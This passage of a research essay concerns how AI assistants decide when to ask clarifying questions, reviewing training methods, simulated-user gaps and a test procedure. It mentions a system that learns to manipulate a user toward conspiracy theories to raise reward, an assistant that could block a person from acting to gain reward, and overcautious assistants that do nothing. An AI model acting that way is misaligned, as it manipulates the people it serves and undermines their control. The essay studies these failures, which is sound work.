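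For language models, the best evidence concerns opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most didn't notice the bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

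The experiments show that suggestions can change what people think, but they don't show how often an ordinary list of options changes what people want done. These researchers biased the suggestions on purpose, and forming an opinion on the death penalty is different from deciding how to organize a folder. Still, if the agent offers to archive, delete or sort the files, the user may pick one and never think of putting dates in the file names. The choice then looks like confirmation that the agent had understood the goal.

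The model can be extended so that the assistant's actions change the user's preferences as well as the outside world, as in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The designer then has to decide which preferences count. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values the first showing at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he values each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, three rounds give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it learns to convert him.

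Scoring everything by the user's original preferences prevents that, but a therapy chatbot that did so would keep encouraging a client's unhealthy ways of thinking, even if the client would later have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the assistant so cautious that it often did nothing.

They reply that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences, so assistants might too. That seems reasonable for everyday tasks, but it means the extension adds a value judgement that no amount of data about the user can settle. The extension also adds computation. Nikolaidis and colleagues needed 520 states for two bottles and three directions of movement, and Javdani and colleagues consider models of this kind intractable for continuous movement.

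Unlike the robot, a language-model assistant can give its reasons. A reason such as "The spreadsheet links to two of these duplicates" may also change what the user wants, but the user can check whether it is true.

### Minutes between corrections

Javdani and colleagues' robot updated its belief about the user's goal and its movement 50 times a second, faster than a person can react, which takes perhaps half a second. A language-model agent may work for 20 minutes or more before the user sees anything.

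Suppose an agent's guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess adds one minute of repair for every minute it goes uncorrected. If the user can object after half a second, the expected repair time is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 seconds. If the user can object only after 20 minutes, it is four minutes. For a single guess, the expected repair time grows in proportion to the time before the user can object.

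In a long task the agent keeps making new guesses. Suppose it makes one every five minutes, spread evenly over the work, each with the same 20% chance of being wrong. In an interval of *T* minutes it makes *T*/5 guesses, and each stands for *T*/2 minutes on average before the user can correct it:

expected repair = (*T*/5) × 0.2 × (*T*/2) = 0.02 × *T*²

Doubling the interval therefore quadruples the repair. If each check-in takes a minute of the user's time, an hour of work looks like this:

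| Interval | Repair per interval | Repair per hour | Check-ins per hour | Total minutes lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 20 minutes | 8 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 60 minutes | 72 | 72 | 1 | 73 |

The best interval between check-ins here is about seven minutes, with 17 minutes lost in total. If guesses were wrong only 5% of the time, the best interval would be about 14 minutes. The calculation also assumes that users notice every mistake at the check-in and that the agent can fix it.

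The robot finding that transfers least well to language models is that a machine can safely act on a weak belief. A robot that moves slightly left at 60% confidence loses very little if it is wrong, because the user's next push corrects it. A language-model agent at 60% confidence can do the same only by taking small steps.

Those who want to extend the framework can reply that the agent can choose how long it works before the user can correct it. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that agents produce a rough draft before starting the full task. For a literature review, this could be a list of themes to check the scope, or one finished paragraph to check the depth and tone. The user can correct the direction after a minute instead of an hour. A draft also helps users who don't yet know what they want. But the user has to read it, and a more detailed draft takes more work to read.

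Calculating the best moments to check in is much harder than choosing a fixed interval, because the agent has to plan several exchanges ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering system simulates 25 replies to look one question ahead. If it repeated this after every reply, planning two questions ahead would take 625 simulated replies, and three ahead would take 15,625. The agent would also need to predict how its work will change between questions and whether the user will be there to answer.

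## Training and testing an assistant on ambiguous requests

REVOIR works out the value of a question during the conversation. Most assistants instead learn their habits in training, and the usual method, preference training, may teach them not to ask. People compare several replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they preferred.

### Why raters undervalue questions

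Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a rater scores replies from 0 to 1. A guess at the more likely reading gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it averages 0.6. A clarifying question might get 0.3, because the rater never sees the good answer that would have followed. Training on these scores therefore favours guessing.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and adds that the rater is usually not the person who wrote the request. A rater who shares the model's reading sees a good answer and can't know that the user meant something else.

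Herlihy and colleagues also used a language model to classify 600 real requests, and it labelled more than 23% as lacking something essential to a good answer. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mostly answered such requests directly or covered many possibilities at length, and seldom asked a short question. The researchers inferred the raters' influence from this behaviour but did not test it by changing what raters saw.

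Later work suggests that short-sighted raters are only part of the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model without raters, and it still rarely asked for clarification. They first trained it to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it asked none when tested on questions about financial documents. Next they rewarded it for the final answer of each conversation, so that a useful clarifying question could earn credit. It then asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. One likely reason is that a model that almost never asks produces very few clarifying questions to reward.

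### Scoring a reply by what follows

One remedy is to simulate the rest of the conversation before scoring a reply. Suppose six of ten simulated users want old drafts archived and four want duplicates deleted. Archiving the drafts at once satisfies six users and scores 0.6. Asking first satisfies all ten and scores 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the effort of answering. Asking therefore scores higher than archiving, whereas it scored lower when a rater saw only one reply.

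In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated future conversation turns to decide which of several replies to label as better. CollabLLM, a training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues published the same year, includes later turns in the reward.

Both methods can credit a question for its consequences, but the credit can be imprecise. A label that records only which reply was better doesn't show how much a question helped. And if a conversation that includes a question ends well, the assistant might have done equally well without asking.

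### Rewarding useful questions directly

Li, Wu and Meng's own remedy, CIGAsk, adds two terms to the reward for a good final answer:

reward = answer quality + 0.3 × gain from each reply + ambiguity bonus

The gain compares how probable the right answer is with and without the user's reply:

gain = ln *p*(right answer | conversation with the reply) − ln *p*(right answer | conversation without it)

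A frozen copy of the model computes these probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the reward for the question is 0.33. The reward is high for "Which period are you asking about?" if the table lists two years, and low for "Could you provide more context?" if the user just repeats the request.

The ambiguity bonus trains the model when to ask. It adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

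Li and colleagues removed each term in turn. Answer quality here is the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
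| All three terms | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the gain improves the answers that follow a question. Freezing the copy also matters, since answer quality fell to 0.607 when the model under training scored its own questions.

The model in the last row would be worse to use than its scores suggest, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so three in five of its interruptions would be needless. The same recipe did much better on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on about 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones, making about one in six interruptions needless. With Gemma, CIGAsk also scored higher than the figure Berant and colleagues reported for their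 trained assistant (0.774 against 0.726), though the two teams tested their systems differently. All of CIGAsk's results come from single training runs, and the bonus requires somebody to label which training requests are ambiguous.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward a question only for what it adds to the agent's own efforts. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, they run the agent several times after a particular question and several times without it:

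value of the question = average result after asking − average result without the question

In the runs without the question, the agent may still ask something else. If results average 0.8 when the agent asks about Ana's drafts and 0.6 when it carries on, the question is worth 0.2. Unlike the value of information for an ideal agent, this value can be negative even when asking carries no penalty, because a real agent may misuse the answer. It can also change as the agent learns, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it during training.

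The results train both the agent and a small controller that predicts which question, if any, is worth asking. With a four-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings they tried, though the size of its lead varied a lot. These are four of them:

| Task | Untrained | Reward for the result only | Best rival | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel choices with hidden preferences | 26.7% | 42.3% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
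| Judging whether an instruction is underspecified | 65.7% | 66.1% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Requests with missing information | 38.7% | 39.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The telecom lead is well within the variation between training runs. CLEAT also beat CollabLLM on all six measures in a separate comparison on requests with missing information, false premises or underspecified instructions.

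Huang and colleagues then changed how they chose which questions to try in training. Compared with choosing without guidance, favouring questions that revealed the most about the user improved results in four settings but lowered them by 3.3 points in airline service and 2.0 in telecom. Choosing by predicted value did better than choosing by information in all six settings. This supports the earlier argument that an assistant should prioritise better results over certainty.

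The trained agent still resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of the requests with missing information. It can ask only about items on a list supplied by a fixed component. The training method also depends on replaying one conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but nearly impossible with a person.

### A building assistant that learns the plan

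The closest link between robot theory and trained assistants is AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues used to train their Minecraft assistant. A person and the assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Each can move, place blocks and break blocks. Both receive +1 for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it further away. Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding decorations requires a lot.

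Earlier assistance games had about ten goals, but here there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for any assistant to keep a probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to give a probability for each of ten block types at each position, which takes 11,000 numbers. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how much reward will follow.

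To choose an action, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulated step works like this:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favouring ones that the network suggests or that have done well in earlier simulations.
2. Draw an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state of the building and estimate the reward by averaging over the network's belief about the blueprint.
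4. Continue from there, and use the network's estimate of later reward where the simulation stops.

The averaging in step 3 follows the same idea as Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting is better. Unlike hindsight optimization, the search also simulates what the person may do next and updates the belief accordingly, so it can account for the possibility that waiting a moment will reveal what to build.

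PPO, a standard learning method that doesn't use this search, failed. It had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early on, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the reward, its best version built only 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. One of those adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such an assistant could get more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. After training, AssistanceZero's network did just as well without the search.

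### A realistic partner for training

The assistant trained with a simulated person, and the choice of simulated person made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight kinds. Those trained purely to earn reward finished houses much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly. Others imitated 18 recorded building sessions by five people. They predicted individual actions well, but their small errors added up, and after ten minutes the best imitator had completed 41% of a house, while real people had completed 80%. Combining imitation with search produced a simulated person that completed 75% in that time and still predicted actions fairly well. Training with this kind of simulated person also produced the best assistants.

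With this partner, Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways of training an assistant. One trained it to predict the person's next action and take that action when confident, much like a code autocomplete tool. Another started with that assistant and trained it to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 245 |
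| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage because it had only nine sessions with the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues left out preference training, partly because a rater could hardly say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up, which is an extreme case of the problem with rating single replies.

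The researchers then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break compared with building alone. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, when it had built walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

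This still differs from open conversation in several ways. The person and the assistant can't talk, so the assistant never has to choose or word a question. The blueprint is complete from the start, the person can always see it, and either player can undo a wrong block in one move. The belief also relies on the grid, whose positions together describe everything the person might want, while a report folder has no comparable list.

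Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language in which each message is an action and a written task description is the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward comes at the end, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. CLEAT already uses several of these elements, though not the search. In both cases, the assistant can learn to help only the kind of user being simulated.

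### How real are simulated users?

Robot researchers usually test with real people, but seldom with more than a few dozen. Most findings about when language models should ask clarifying questions come from thousands of conversations with simulated users. The large samples make the averages precise, but those averages may not hold for real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users resemble people. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent throughout. They scored each simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100, based on its style, how it gave information, how it dealt with uncertainty and errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how it rated the agent. The best simulator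 scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users gave more details up front, complained less and wrote longer messages. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more lifelike but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

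Even deciding whether the agent had succeeded was difficult. People thought it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. The check may have missed some acceptable solutions, and people may have missed some mistakes. A test that counts wrong guesses has to distinguish these cases.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each work through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulations also predicted the real success rate less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for speakers of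 Standard American English. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

With American participants, the agent did better than in simulation on the hardest tasks and worse on moderately easy ones. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Part of that gap is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

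Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user caused the failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People left things out, misunderstood, or did only part of what the task required. A good question might have prevented these failures.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users in 10,000 conversations about coding and writing. A language model described each user's behaviour, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often each group occurred. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the gap was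 larger for writing. It missed terse and commanding users and invented friendly ones who offered thanks and greetings.

Some of the difference may come from the assistants, since the simulated users talked to a newer one than the real users did. Simulators came fairly close to people in how they made requests and gave background, but differed more in style and in how they responded from turn to turn. Using conversations from two simulators could also help. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap to 0.226, still about eight times the difference between groups of real users.

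### What the gaps do to results about asking

None of these three studies tested whether an assistant asks at the right time. We can only infer what their results mean for asking, and those inferences don't all agree.

| How simulated users differ | Probable effect on a test of asking |
|---|---|
| They give more details up front | Questions look less necessary than they are |
| They cooperate and seldom lose patience | Questions look cheaper and more reliable than they are |
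| They object less when something goes wrong | An assistant that guesses and waits for corrections gets too few |
| They ask about twice as many questions themselves | The user clears up confusion that the assistant should have noticed |
| They rate conversations more favourably | Annoyance at needless questions doesn't show |
| They resemble some groups better than others | A good average hides people whom the assistant serves badly |

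A developer therefore can't correct simulated results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In the earlier example with readings at 70% and 30%, guessing was worth 0.7 and asking 0.9. If only 70% of real users give a usable answer and the effort of answering subtracts 0.25 instead of 0.1, asking is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.66. That is less than guessing, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have wrongly chosen to have the assistant ask.

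Training can introduce the same errors, because an assistant that gets unhelpful replies to its questions learns that asking doesn't help. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as CIGAsk's simulated user, the trained assistant asked for clarification on only 46% of the ambiguous questions, instead of 87%. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller model's reply matched the user's intention only once.

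### A test procedure

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant asks well could proceed as follows.

1. **Write requests in pairs.** Give each ambiguous request a clear twin that includes the missing detail. Add some requests where the ambiguity makes no difference, and some where the assistant can settle it by reading a file. Then weight the results to match the mix that real users send, because a test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests understates how many interruptions will be needless.

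2. **Count needless questions and wrong guesses separately.** Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and an assistant that doesn't ask about one of these guesses wrong 40% of the time. One assistant asks about 90% of the ambiguous requests and 25% of the clear ones. A more reserved one asks about 60% and 3%.

| | Useful questions | Needless questions | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager assistant | 180 | 200 | 8 |
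| Reserved assistant | 120 | 24 | 32 |

3. **Vary the cost of asking.** If a wrong guess costs 1 and each question costs *c*, the eager assistant loses 380*c* + 8 and the reserved one 144*c* + 32. The eager assistant is better only if a question costs less than about 0.10. The developer should also tell the assistant when the user is busy and check that it asks less.

4. **Allow corrections, and include damage that they can't undo.** If the user can put a wrong guess right at a cost of 0.15, the eager assistant is better only when a question costs less than 0.015. If the mistake also does damage worth 2, the limit rises to 0.22. Some simulated users should overlook mistakes, as people do.

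5. **Use several kinds of simulated user.** At least one should be terse, one impatient and one unable to answer. Changing only the model that played the user moved GPT-4o's success rate in Seshadri and colleagues' tests from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a lead of a few points with one simulator means little. Developers should also keep the simulators they use for testing separate from those they used in training.

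6. **Confirm the result with people.** Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones, followed by a check that the ranking of the agents stays the same. As in the robot studies, each person should try several versions, in varying order, and say how much in control they felt. The participants should differ in dialect, age and experience.

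Some of those people should also bring their own tasks. In both customer-service studies, participants read their goal from written instructions, so they could look up the answer to most questions. Someone tidying their own folder may have to open it and think before they can answer.
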